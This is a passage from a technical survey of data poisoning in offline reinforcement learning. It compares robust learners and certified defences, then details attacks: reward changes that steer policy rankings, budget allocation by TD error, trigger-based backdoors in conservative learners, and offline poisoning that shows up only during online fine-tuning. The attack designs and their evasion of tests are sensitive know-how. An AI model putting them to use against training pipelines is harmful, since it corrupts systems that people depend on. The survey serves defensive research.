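Robust IQL makes three changes to IQL. It rescales the states to a common range. It replaces the squared error in the value fit with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so extreme targets have less influence. It also trains several Q-networks and uses a low quantile of their estimates, whereas IQL uses the lower of two. Records on which the networks' estimates differ more therefore receive lower values and less weight in the imitation step. This penalty applies to records in the dataset, whereas ordinary pessimism penalises disagreement about actions outside it.

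The Huber loss was the most important of the three in tests with mixed corruption, mainly because false next states produce extreme targets. False rewards did not noticeably change the distribution of targets in these experiments. The Huber loss limits the influence of extreme targets, so it does not help against false rewards that stay within the honest range, and it can make the estimate worse. In its limiting form it fits the median, and after the attack B's median reward is 1, which is further from the true mean of 0.4 than B's average of 0.9 is.

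The normalised scores for attacks on the rewards alone are as follows.

| | Imitation | EDAC | CQL | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah, random | 35.8 | 38.6 | 32.6 | 42.3 | 43.6 |
| walker2d, random | 16.0 | 4.3 | 69.4 | 65.3 | 83.2 |
| hopper, random | 19.5 | 2.6 | 70.8 | 69.7 | 84.8 |
| halfcheetah, sign flip | 35.8 | 40.3 | −1.7 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| walker2d, sign flip | 16.0 | 57.3 | 67.0 | 73.5 | 85.0 |
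| hopper, sign flip | 19.5 | 21.2 | 49.6 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

Robust IQL raises IQL's average score over the three tasks from 59 to 71 with random rewards and from 58 to 65 with flipped rewards. The gain is much larger with randomly corrupted next states, where the average rises from 19 to 58.

The sign flip that Yang and colleagues call adversarial multiplies the affected rewards by −1, with no optimisation. They did optimise the corruption of states, actions and next states, using gradients from trained value functions. If a random 30% of records are flipped, the average reward of every state-action pair becomes 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r. The signal is weaker and noisier, but the ranking of policies is unchanged on average. IQL even scored higher on walker2d with flipped rewards than with random ones.

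The benchmark itself may account for part of the scores. Li and colleagues obtained scores between 42 and 67 on walker2d-medium-replay using ATAC without any true rewards. A respectable score under reward corruption therefore does not prove that a learner has separated true labels from false ones.

### Later methods for deep learners

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, start from the Decision Transformer, which needs no Q-function. They found it more resistant than Q-learning methods to random corruption of 30% of the records, especially when only a tenth of the data was available. Their Robust Decision Transformer adds three components:

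- It randomly drops parts of the network's internal representation during training, so that the model relies less on any single corrupted input.
- It gives a label with prediction error δ the weight exp(−βδ²).
- It replaces labels whose errors are extreme outliers with the model's own predictions.

Across random and adversarial corruption the result was 29% better than the plain Decision Transformer.

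The last two components assume that false labels are the ones that fit badly. This is reasonable for scattered noise but fails once false labels dominate some part of the data. If a model predicts 0.9 for B, the remaining 20 zeros have an error of 0.9 and the 180 ones an error of 0.1. All 20 zeros are correct, so the weighting suppresses the best evidence left. Disagreement between networks has a similar weakness, because the attack lowers the variance of B's rewards from 0.24 to 0.09, which reduces one source of disagreement.

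Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, repair the dataset before training. They train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the partly corrupted data and use it to flag suspicious records. They then train a second diffusion model on the remaining records to reconstruct the flagged ones. Deleting the corrupted records instead did not fully restore performance, particularly with little data, because it broke up the sequences of steps.

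They applied random noise and gradient-optimised noise, each at a 30% rate, either to states alone or to states, actions and rewards together. Repair raised average scores by about 69% for Q-learning methods under random noise and by 24% across all methods under optimised noise. They didn't test false rewards alone, so the results don't show whether the method detects a plausible but false reward.

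These experiments also cast doubt on how widely Robust IQL's advantage holds. Without repair, it scored lower on average than plain IQL in three of the four settings, for example 27.5 against 33.6 when optimised noise affected all three elements. Many of the datasets were small, and a false state in a stored trajectory also appears as the next state in the preceding record.

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, change only the optimiser. The replacement searches for network weights around which the loss stays low, on the hypothesis that corrupted data create narrow minima that generalise badly. Using it with IQL and Robust IQL improved both algorithms under random and adversarial corruption. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) extends the problem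 to learners that continue training online, with corruption in both the offline and online phases.

None of these methods has a guarantee for a stated fraction of poisoned rewards. Corruption spread over 30% of a dataset is also a different test from a small amount of corruption aimed at a few actions. The policy contrast attack of Xu, Gumaste and Singh, which changes rewards so that bad policies supported by the data look good, is closer to the worst case.

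### Certificates by partition and vote

A certificate is a guarantee calculated for a particular training procedure and dataset. It covers every attack within a stated budget, whether random or optimised, so it doesn't depend on which attacks the researchers thought to test. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced certificates for offline reinforcement learning under poisoning. Its threat model lets the attacker add, remove or replace whole trajectories, including their rewards.

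COPA divides the trajectories into u parts, 50 in the main experiments. A hash function assigns each trajectory to a part based only on that trajectory's contents, so changing one trajectory never moves another. COPA trains a separate policy on each part, and in every state the policies vote on the action. Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one part, so it can switch at most one vote. Replacing a trajectory counts as a removal plus an addition.

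Suppose 35 policies vote to brake and 15 to continue. Each switched vote reduces the lead of 20 by two, so nine switches cannot change the outcome. COPA therefore certifies the action against nine added or removed trajectories, or four replaced ones. Even a unanimous vote of 50 is safe against only about 25 changes, however many trajectories the dataset contains. Splitting the dataset into more parts allows certification against more changes, but each policy then learns from less data.

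Two variants also count votes from recent states, one over a fixed window and the other over an adjustable one. They raised the budgets in the Atari game Freeway, where the right action tends to stay the same for several steps, but often did not raise them in Breakout or in a highway-driving task.

This action certificate guarantees that the policy acts as it would have acted on clean data, though that action may still be bad. The certificate is useful even when the defender holds only the poisoned dataset. If the lead in the observed votes is large enough, every dataset within the budget, including the clean one, leads to the same action.

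COPA's second certificate is a lower bound on the total reward. For increasing attacker budgets, a search finds every action the attacker could cause in each state, follows all the resulting paths and records the lowest total. The search requires discrete actions, a fixed starting state and an environment without randomness. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length.

### Certificates from noisy training

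In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) replace partitioning with differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training so that changing a few records can only slightly alter the probability of any training result. Differential privacy was designed to protect the people in a dataset, but limiting the influence of each record also limits what a poisoner can achieve.

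If total rewards lie between 0 and b, the average reward after poisoning satisfies

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−p) · ( J(clean) − bδ )

The privacy level p grows with the number of changed records, and δ is a small failure probability. Leaving δ aside, p = 0.69 guarantees half the clean reward. Liu and colleagues also use a second form of differential privacy, which gave better limits in all their tests. Unlike COPA's, the reward guarantee holds in random environments and for continuous actions.

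On Freeway, the method guarantees at least half the reward with up to 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, against 0.008% for COPA. On Breakout, the figures are 2.05% and 0.0075%. These percentages should be compared with care, because the number of parts limits how many trajectories COPA can certify, so its percentage falls as the dataset grows. In Liu and colleagues' Freeway dataset of 976 trajectories, 0.008% would be less than a tenth of one trajectory. COPA's reward search also covers only the first 400 of Freeway's 2,000 steps and the first 75 of Breakout's 600, because longer searches take too much computation.

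The action certificates allow a closer comparison, at noise levels where both methods have similar rewards on clean data.

| Average over the steps of a game (DQN) | Clean reward, COPA | Clean reward, noisy training | Certified trajectories, COPA | Certified trajectories, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.4 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 58.7 |
| Breakout | 325.7 | 320.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |

Noisy training tolerates almost six times as many poisoned trajectories on Freeway, but only slightly more on Breakout.

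The noise also lowers performance on uncorrupted data. On Freeway, the reward falls from 20.1 without noise to 16.0 at the highest level tested. On Breakout, it falls from 385 to 268 with DQN, a standard Q-learning algorithm, and from 389 to 103 with C51, which predicts the whole distribution of returns. On the continuous halfcheetah task, it falls from 96.5 to 83.4 with IQL.

A tolerance counted in trajectories can overstate the protection against an attacker who edits single rewards. The 7.17% on Freeway is about 70 trajectories of roughly 2,000 steps each, and the attacker may rewrite every step in them. When the attacker instead edits individual records anywhere in the finished dataset, Liu and colleagues report tolerating only about ten times as many records as trajectories. That suggests a tolerance of hundreds of records out of 2 million, or a few hundredths of one per cent.

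Calculating the reward guarantee also requires an estimate of the clean reward. Liu and colleagues obtained it by training 50 policies and playing 500 games with them. A hospital that chose offline learning to avoid trials on patients cannot test policies this way. The action certificates require only the votes of the trained policies. The designer also doesn't have to fix ε before training, because the certificates give the largest amount of corruption each decision can withstand, but someone still has to judge whether a real attacker would exceed that amount.

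## Attacks that steer a learner within its data

A pessimistic learner is easy to predict because it returns one of the best policies that the data support, judged by the rewards in the data. An attacker can therefore cause a bad result by changing how the supported policies appear to rank, without knowing the algorithm or steering the learner away from the data. Xu and colleagues use this observation to state a condition for a successful attack, and they test an attack based on it.

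### When a reward change works

As before, J_r(π) is the value of a policy under the true reward r, and J_r̃(π) is its value under a false reward r̃. Xu and colleagues assume that, for some small slack ρ, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

J_r(π̂) ≥ max J_r(π) − ρ

where the maximum is over the policies that the data support. This leaves out algorithms that ignore rewards. An algorithm that always returned the same good policy would be immune to reward poisoning, but it would not be learning from rewards either.

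On data whose rewards all follow r̃, the learner therefore comes within ρ of the best supported policy under r̃. Suppose the attacker wants the true value of the learned policy to be below V. The attack is certain to succeed if some supported policy π₁ with J_r(π₁) < V satisfies

J_r̃(π₁) > J_r̃(π₂) + ρ for every supported π₂ with J_r(π₂) ≥ V

Every π₂ then has an apparent value more than ρ below the best, so the learner cannot return it. Every successful attack must satisfy the same inequality with −ρ in place of +ρ. The two conditions coincide when ρ = 0.

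If the data has positive bias, so that every supported policy earns at least V, there is no π₁, and the attacker cannot push the learner below V by changing the rewards.

Suppose that the data support three policies with true values of 90, 60 and 20, that ρ is 5, and that the attacker wants a result below 50. Raising the worst policy's apparent value by 38 and lowering the best one's by 38 brings them to 58 and 52. The attack still fails, because the middle policy appears to be worth 60 and the learner may return it. The attacker also has to lower the middle policy's apparent value by 8 or more, since overlooking even one good policy can make the attack fail.

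How much an attacker must change the rewards depends on how much the policies overlap. A changed reward affects only the policies that visit that state and action, and if a good and a bad policy both visit it, their ranking hardly changes. The useful changes are therefore where the two behave differently. In small problems, exact tests can show whether a reward change can impose a given target policy, but with neural networks and unknown dynamics, the attacker has to rely on heuristics.

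### The policy contrast attack

The heuristic of Xu and colleagues makes a bad supported policy look good by raising the rewards of recorded actions close to those that policy would take. It also makes good supported policies look bad by lowering the rewards of actions close to theirs. The attacker finds both kinds of policy by training a learner on the dataset, which requires the whole dataset but no access to the environment or the victim's algorithm. In the experiments, the attacker and the victim always used different algorithms.

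Either part of the attack alone did much less damage. Xu and colleagues suggest that lowering the apparent value of good policies fails because the attacker does not find all of them, as in the example. They also suggest that raising the apparent value of a bad policy can fail even when that policy looks best, because the learner may settle on a good policy that still looks nearly as good.

The budget equals the total absolute change made by inverting a random 30% of the rewards. Inverting a reward r changes it by 2|r|, so the budget is about 0.6 times the sum of all absolute rewards. No single change may exceed twice the largest absolute reward. Inverting every reward takes 3.3 times this budget, and Xu and colleagues include it as the ideal attack for someone with no budget limit.

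They also adapted two attacks from online learning, random policy promote (RPP) and random policy invert (RPI), which target arbitrary policies instead of supported ones. The table gives normalised scores averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and learner | Clean | Random inversion, 30% | Policy contrast | RPP | RPI | Full inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 89.0 | 81.3 | 13.1 |
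| hopper-medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 88.2 | 97.4 | 16.9 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 1.1 |
| walker2d-medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 80.1 | 67.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | 60.2 | 37.5 | −0.2 |
| hopper-medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 86.1 | 19.2 | 0.7 |
| Sum | 488.4 | 414.3 | 331.4 | 402.6 | 359.4 | 99.3 |

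The policy contrast attack removes 32% of the total score, while random inversion removes 15% with the same amount of corruption. Of the 74 points lost to random inversion, 60 come from hopper-medium-replay. The gap is wider on the other five datasets, where policy contrast removes 25% and random inversion 3%. Tests with randomly flipped rewards are therefore a poor guide to the damage an attacker can do by choosing which records to corrupt.

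The attack lowered scores most on the medium-replay datasets for walker2d and hopper, by about 60%. On the other four datasets, the losses were between 11% and 22%. This pattern fits the survival-instinct experiments, in which false rewards also had more influence when the data contained many ways to survive.

Other attacks were sometimes stronger than policy contrast. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, RPP reduced the score to 1.7, almost as low as full inversion did, while policy contrast reduced it only to 37.8. On hopper-medium-replay, RPI and random inversion also produced lower average scores than policy contrast, but the runs varied too much for a firm ranking. Xu and colleagues expect attacks on arbitrary policies to waste much of their budget, because learners are mostly limited to policies that the data support. The halfcheetah result is an exception, possibly because medium-replay data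 include the early stages of training, so a random policy may be well supported. The experiments do not test this explanation.

With the most damaging of the four limited attacks on each dataset, the total is 284.2, a loss of 42%. A good score under one attack does not bound the loss under another, so anyone testing a learner should run several.

When Xu and colleagues cut the largest allowed change to a single reward to 1.5 times and then once the largest absolute reward, on two datasets, the attack did slightly more damage. With the same total budget, an attacker making smaller changes can alter more records and so affect more policies. Raising the total budget to equal 40% random inversion made the attack stronger, and lowering it to 20% made the attack weaker, though still effective.

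Xu and colleagues ran the attack against TD3+BC, CQL, ReBRAC and AWAC on hopper-medium-expert. It harmed all four learners, but AWAC much less than the others. Like IQL, AWAC trains its policy by weighted imitation, which accounts for most of IQL's resilience to scattered corruption. But the AWAC result comes from a single dataset, and IQL lost 60% of its score on walker2d-medium-replay, so weighted imitation is not a reliable defence against reward changes chosen by an attacker.

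### Full inversion and the records of falls

If Xu and colleagues' assumption holds, fully inverting the rewards should lead the learner to nearly the worst policy that the data support. Five of the six scores fell by more than 80%. The sixth, CQL on walker2d-medium, fell only from 81.8 to 67.7. But Li and colleagues, who also trained CQL on negated rewards from the same task, reported a score of 14.5.

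The two papers share three combinations of dataset and learner for which a comparison is possible.

| | Xu: true reward | Xu: inverted | Li: true reward | Li: negated, falls removed | Li: true reward, falls removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d-medium, CQL | 81.8 | 67.7 | 81.4 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| walker2d-medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | −0.2 | 57.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| hopper-medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 0.7 | 79.7 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

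Different handling of falls is the most likely explanation for the disagreement on walker2d-medium. In Li and colleagues' control run, which used correct rewards, removing the records of falls was enough to make CQL collapse. Xu and colleagues define full inversion as a change to the rewards only and don't mention removing any records, so their data presumably still contained the falls.

Differences in the data probably do not explain the gap, because the two clean scores are almost equal. Network size does not explain it either. Xu and colleagues built their learners on CORL, a library of offline algorithms by Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022), and CORL's default CQL has three hidden layers in its Q-networks. Li and colleagues used two, but when they repeated their runs with three layers and a slightly different policy network, CQL scored 13.3 instead of 14.5. Other settings, such as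 the strength of the penalty, may have contributed. Neither paper reports running CQL in Li and colleagues' code on negated rewards with the falls kept, which would settle the question.

Falling ends the losses under an inverted reward, so if the data contained falls, CQL's score of 67.7 needs explaining. Imitation scores 68.1 on this dataset, so CQL may have stayed so close to the recorded actions that the rewards hardly mattered. The data also contain fewer falls than the medium-replay set. The average episode lasts 840 of 1,000 steps, compared with 276 in medium-replay, where IQL's score dropped to about zero. A learner this close to imitation does not satisfy the assumption behind the attack, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real algorithms may not satisfy it strictly. Such a learner is also harder to steer, and the policy contrast attack left CQL with a score of 73.1.

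The scores in the other two rows match, but they may have different causes, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In Li and colleagues' runs, IQL and CQL failed on those datasets even with correct rewards once the falls were gone. Under full inversion with the falls kept, one would expect a robot that learned to fall quickly to score near zero.

The gap is larger on hopper-medium-expert, where TD3+BC scored 16.9 with inverted rewards and the five learners that Li and colleagues tested scored between 88.6 and 95.3 with negated ones. Removing the falls could account for much of this gap, but TD3+BC may also be more vulnerable to wrong rewards. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, where no episode ends in a fall, it scored 13.1, while ATAC, IQL and CQL scored between 37.9 and 42.4. Li and colleagues also tuned their learners by the true score, which favours those learners.

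If a designer trusts the marks that identify failures, deleting the marked records before training may be an easy protection, but it is safe only with a suitable learner. With true rewards, the deletion lowered ATAC's score on hopper-medium-expert from 104.2 to 98.9 and CQL's from 88.8 to 47.4.

### Spending the budget on influential records

Another approach is to choose records by their effect on training instead of by the policies they support. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the temporal-difference (TD) error for this. The TD error of a record is the gap between its Q-learning target and the current estimate Q(s, a). If εᵢ is the size of the change to record i and δᵢ its TD error, they solve

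maximise Σ |δᵢ| εᵢ subject to Σ εᵢ² ≤ C

The solution makes each change proportional to |δᵢ|, so the attack makes its largest changes to the records that the value estimate fits worst. Unlike the policy contrast attack, this one can also change the recorded states, so a guarantee that covers only false rewards does not apply.

Qiu and colleagues compared their attack with three simpler ones on walker2d. The first adds random noise, the second changes randomly chosen records in a harmful direction, and the third picks records with high TD errors but gives each the same limit. They varied two budget parameters while keeping the product of the two at about 0.005. The table shows average returns (not normalised scores) at the setting where their attack did the most damage.

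| | Clean | Random noise | Random records, harmful direction | High TD error, equal limits | Global allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 3,152 | 2,129 | 929 | 681 |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 1,653 | 652 | 522 |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 1,524 | 565 | 411 |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,587 | 1,291 | 1,197 |

Most of the damage to CQL comes from choosing the direction and the records, which together lower its return by 2,223 compared with random noise. The allocation rule lowers it by another 248. At a neighbouring setting, CQL's return was slightly lower with equal limits (859) than with global allocation (924). At the least damaging setting, global allocation reduced CQL's return by 28%, compared with 82% in the table.

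The learners rank differently under attack. IQL earns less than half of CQL's return without the attack but the highest return of the four with it. BCQ and BEAR, which limit the policy to supported actions, lose more than 80% of their return. A support constraint gives little protection when the attacker can distort the values of the supported actions.

The allocation is optimal only for the simplified problem. In the full formula, a record's influence also depends on how strongly the other records constrain the estimate. Qiu and colleagues drop that term because it takes too much computation for a neural network. In the two-action example, A has 49 times as many records as B, so changing one of B's rewards moves B's average 49 times as far as the same change to one of A's rewards moves A's average. The TD error does not capture this difference, so a stronger attack on rare behaviour may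 be possible within the same budget.

The evidence is also narrower than the paper's claims. The paper describes experiments on three robots but gives results only for walker2d. It claims that the changes escape statistical detection but reports no detection test.

### Backdoors in conservative learners

The attacks described so far lower the learner's performance in general, so a test of the trained policy could reveal them. A backdoor attack leaves normal behaviour mostly intact and makes the policy fail when a particular signal, the trigger, appears in its input. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor attack designed for conservative offline learners. The attack changes the state, action and reward in 5% of the records but leaves the next state unchanged.

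Each false record combines a trigger in the state with a poor action and a high reward. The trigger is a value that occurs in honest data but does not fit the rest of the state. The action stays close to a recorded one, because CQL would lower the value of an action far outside the data even with a high recorded reward. As in the previous attack, the false records replace the records with the largest TD errors.

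Conservatism offers little protection here because the attacker chooses the states and actions in the false records as well as their rewards. These records make up only 5% of the dataset, but they are nearly all the records that contain the trigger, which marks the states the attacker wants to control. The poor action appears often in those states, so its penalty is small.

Zhao and colleagues trained on the medium datasets and then showed the trigger to the policy at regular intervals. The figures are average returns.

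| | No trigger | Every 10 steps | Every 20 steps | Every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d, CQL | 3,430 | 452 | 3,166 | 3,176 |
| walker2d, IQL | 1,429 | 141 | 877 | 1,061 |
| walker2d, BCQ | 2,035 | 372 | 1,078 | 1,518 |
| halfcheetah, CQL | 4,726 | 2,873 | 3,669 | 4,266 |
| halfcheetah, IQL | 4,672 | 2,395 | 2,851 | 3,826 |
| halfcheetah, BCQ | 4,607 | 3,288 | 3,832 | 4,272 |
| hopper, CQL | 1,941 | 33 | 1,377 | 1,930 |
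| hopper, IQL | 1,057 | 35 | 942 | 997 |
| hopper, BCQ | 2,174 | 1,139 | 1,605 | 2,060 |

CQL lost 87% of its return on walker2d and 98% on hopper when the trigger appeared every 10 steps, but only 8% on walker2d when it appeared every 20 steps. The robots can evidently recover from an occasional bad action, so the attacker must also frequently influence what the policy observes after deployment. A continuous burst of 20 triggered steps had an intermediate effect, reducing CQL's return on walker2d to 1,791.

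The comparison attack was BAFFLE, an earlier backdoor method, which poisoned 10% of the records. On walker2d with a trigger every ten steps, CQL's return was 1,336 under BAFFLE and 452 under the new attack, which poisoned half as many records. With a trigger every 20 steps, the returns were almost equal, at 3,234 and 3,166. On hopper, BAFFLE cut CQL's return to 951 even without a trigger, from about 2,000 normally, so an ordinary test would have exposed it.

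A larger budget can also work against the attacker. When Zhao and colleagues raised their budget to 10%, CQL's return without a trigger fell to 2,382 on walker2d and 937 on hopper. The choice of records mattered more than their number. With 5% of the records chosen at random, CQL still earned 2,972 on walker2d with a trigger every ten steps.

The experiments lack a control that shows how the trigger affects a policy trained on clean data. The trigger is itself a disturbance because it gives the robot a false reading of its own state. With randomly chosen records, it also reduced CQL's return on hopper, from 1,989 to 1,031. Some of the drop to 33 may therefore come from the false reading rather than the backdoor.

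Certificates that count poisoned trajectories are poorly suited to this threat. If the false records were spread evenly, an average walker2d episode of 840 steps would contain about 42 of them, so every trajectory in the dataset would count as poisoned.

### Damage that appears after offline training

Many designers train a policy offline first and then let it keep learning online. Yu, Kang and Zhang (2024), in *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL*, show that false rewards in the offline stage can stay hidden until the online stage begins. The learner they attack trains offline with CQL and then switches to soft actor-critic (SAC), an online algorithm without the conservative penalty.

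The attack raises the estimated values of actions outside the data while keeping the offline policy about as good as before. A bandit example shows why this can work. Suppose the best recorded arm is worth 8, and an untried arm is worth 1 and has a cautious estimate of 0. If poisoning raises both arms' estimates by 10, they become 18 and 10, and the learner still picks the best arm. Once it goes online, unpoisoned rewards bring that arm's estimate down towards 8. The untried arm keeps its estimate of 10, so the learner switches to it and earns 1.

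An attacker who can change only rewards cannot directly raise all estimates evenly, because the data contain no rewards for untried actions. The method instead searches for changes to the recorded rewards that raise all estimates evenly through the network's generalisation. It runs this search on a substitute learner, so the attacker needs neither the victim's model nor access to the environment.

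The attack in the version of *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning* submitted for review changed the rewards of 2% of the records in three robot tasks. The changes averaged at most 4 and never exceeded 5. In all three tasks, the return during offline training stayed close to that of a learner with clean data. Early in online training, the return on hopper fell from about 3,000 to 2,600, or to 2,000 when the attacker had access to the victim's model. On walker2d it fell from about 3,800 to 2,500, while the clean learner's return varied between 3,200 and 4,000. The return also dropped on halfcheetah. Adding the same amount to every selected reward had almost no effect in these tasks.

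In Frozen Lake, a small grid world where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the attacker could change the reward in every record, by at most 0.1 on average. The attack reduced the online return from 0.65 to 0.3, while changing all rewards equally left it above 0.45. Even when the average change was limited to 0.02, the attack pushed the return below 0.35.

The reward changes in the robot tasks were rare but large. Unpoisoned rewards in the hopper task lie between 0 and 6, so adding 4 to any reward above 2 raises it above 6. A range check might detect part of the attack, but Yu and colleagues did not test one.

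Pessimism works as intended during the offline stage, because it keeps the policy away from the overrated actions. For the same reason, testing the policy before the switch doesn't reveal them. After the switch, the learner tries these actions and corrects its estimates, and its return eventually recovers, but offline learning was meant to avoid such trials.

Yu and colleagues leave defences to future work. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* studies the related problem of corruption in both the offline and online stages. It finds that corrupted data make the policy heavy-tailed, giving extreme actions too much probability, which makes online exploration inefficient. Reweighting to counter this effect improved results on D4RL tasks by about 13.6%.

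## Which target policies can be imposed by changing rewards

The policy contrast attack only aims to make a learner perform worse. A more ambitious attacker wants the learner to adopt a specific target policy. If the learner estimates the reward for each state and action separately, the attacker can impose any target that the data cover by changing rewards alone, given a large enough budget. If actions share features, some targets require a larger budget and others are impossible.

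### The smallest change that works

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, study a learner without pessimism. It estimates the transition probabilities and the average reward of each state-action pair from a fixed dataset, then computes the best policy for those estimates. The attacker knows the data and the method, and replaces the recorded rewards r⁰ with new ones, r:

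minimise ‖r − r⁰‖ subject to Q(s, π_T(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + m

for every state s and every action a other than the target action π_T(s). Q is the Q-value under the new rewards. The margin m rules out ties, so the learner has only one best policy to choose. All the constraints are linear in the rewards, which makes the problem convex, and standard software finds the cheapest attack.

A solution always exists if the data contain every state-action pair at least once. One solution sets the reward to m for the target action in each state and to 0 for every other action. Following the target then earns m at every step, and any single deviation loses m. If m is at most 1, the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a range check would not catch them.

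The cheapest attack is often much smaller. Let Δ be the largest gap in any state between the best other action's Q-value and the target action's Q-value on honest data, plus m. If the attacker pays for the total absolute change, the cost of the best attack lies between

½(1 − γ) · Δ · n_min and ½(1 + γ) · Δ · N

where n_min is the number of records of the rarest pair and N is the size of the dataset.

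These bounds are loose. In a two-state example, staying in a state gives a reward of 1, moving to the other state gives 0, and γ is 0.9. The dataset has one record of each of the four state-action pairs. To make the learner move at every step with m = 1, the attacker swaps the two rewards in each state, which is a total change of 4. The bounds only place this total between 0.1 and 7.6.

Ma and colleagues changed the rewards in a grid maze so that the learner took a route they had chosen. The change had a Euclidean norm of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the full reward vector. In a second maze, the norms were 0.38 and 11.09.

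The best attack also depends on how the size of the change is measured. In the two-action dataset, the attacker can make B lead by 0.01 with a total change of 42 to B's 200 rewards alone. If the attacker instead minimises the Euclidean length of the change, the best attack also lowers each of A's 9,800 rewards by about 0.004.

### Cautious learners and several players

Confidence bounds do little to stop a targeted attack. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) requires the lower confidence bound of each target action to exceed the upper bound of every alternative by a margin. The target action then ranks highest under every estimate within the bounds, so the attacker doesn't need to know whether the learner is pessimistic or optimistic. In the two-action dataset, the attacker must change 64 rewards to do this, compared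 with 58 if the attacker knows that the learner ranks actions by their lower bounds.

The main case is a group of learners who train on one shared dataset of joint actions. The attacker makes each learner's target action the best one whatever the others do, and a linear program finds the smallest change to the rewards that achieves this. The total change can be smaller than if the attacker targeted the learners one by one. In one two-player game, the target action gives a player a reward of 3 or 1, depending on the other player's action, and the alternative gives 2 or 0. The target is already better in both cases, so no change is necessary. An attacker who ignores the other player's action sees only a mixture of 3s and 1s against a mixture of 2s and 0s, and may change rewards unnecessarily.

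For some datasets, however, the change in rewards that the attack requires grows exponentially with the number of players n. If each player has A actions, the lower bound is proportional to n·Aⁿ⁻¹. With ten actions per player, this factor is 20 for two players and 50,000 for five.

The attack also needs data on every joint action, because otherwise it can fail against some learners. Against a single pessimistic learner, good coverage of the target policy's actions is enough. Pessimism helps the attacker here because the penalty already ranks actions missing from the data last.

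### Working backwards from the attack

An attacker who wants to change the rewards as little as possible stops once the target policy's score exceeds every other policy's by a margin m, where the score is the discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) describes a defence that relies on this behaviour. The learner is given the transition probabilities and a poisoned reward function R̂. The defence assumes that R̂ is the closest function to the true reward function, in Euclidean distance, that gives the target policy this margin.

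The learner first computes the best policy under R̂, which is the attacker's target. It then looks for policies that differ from the target in one action and score exactly m less. A minimal attack leaves such exact gaps where it had to hold an alternative down. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the true reward function must have the form

R = R̂ + Σᵢ αᵢ (dᵢ − d_T), with every αᵢ ≥ 0

where d_T gives the discounted share of time that the target policy spends on each state-action pair, and dᵢ gives the same for the i-th policy with an exact gap. The amounts αᵢ are unknown.

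The defence picks the policy with the best worst-case score over all these possible rewards. It does this by solving a linear program that maximises the score under R̂, subject to Σ d·(dᵢ − d_T) ≥ 0 for each i, where d is the chosen policy's distribution and the sum runs over state-action pairs. Under this constraint, positive αᵢ cannot lower the score, so the policy's true score is at least its score under R̂.

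In the two-action example with m = 0.1, the smallest attack on the reward function lowers A from 0.6 to 0.45 and raises B from 0.4 to 0.55. The learner infers that the true means of A and B are 0.45 + α and 0.55 − α. The constraint requires it to choose A at least as often as B, and the best such policy chooses each half the time. This policy earns 0.5 whatever α is. Without the defence, the learner would earn 0.4, while the best action earns 0.6.

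If nobody attacked and the true means are 0.45 and 0.55, the same policy loses 0.05 in expected reward. As with ε, the designer has to set an upper limit on the attacker's margin without being able to estimate it from the data. If the limit is below the real margin, the defence returns the target policy. An attacker can therefore defeat any finite limit by changing the rewards enough to create a larger margin.

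The guarantee also fails if the attack is not minimal. Suppose a third action, C, has a true mean of 0.1, and the attacker reports 0.30 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.45 for C. C is then the only action with the smallest gap, so a learner whose limit is at least 0.1 mixes B and C. It earns 0.25, less than the 0.4 it would have earned without the defence. This attack has a little over twice the Euclidean length of the minimal one. Banihashem and colleagues leave attacks with a different structure to future work.

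The defence can do worse than the target policy, even against a minimal attack, when actions strongly affect which states come next. The paper proves that in such cases the gap can be arbitrarily large, depending on the true reward function.

In a chain of four states, the target policy had a true score of −0.42, compared with 0.03 for the defence and 0.34 for the best policy. The defence also improved on the target policy in a navigation task and a grid world when the designer's limit was high enough. Random noise added to the rewards after the attack weakened the defence, because the gaps were no longer exact and the learner missed some of them. Rewards estimated from a finite dataset contain this kind of noise. A wider tolerance for what counts as an exact gap helped when there was noise but lowered performance when there was none.

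### When actions share features

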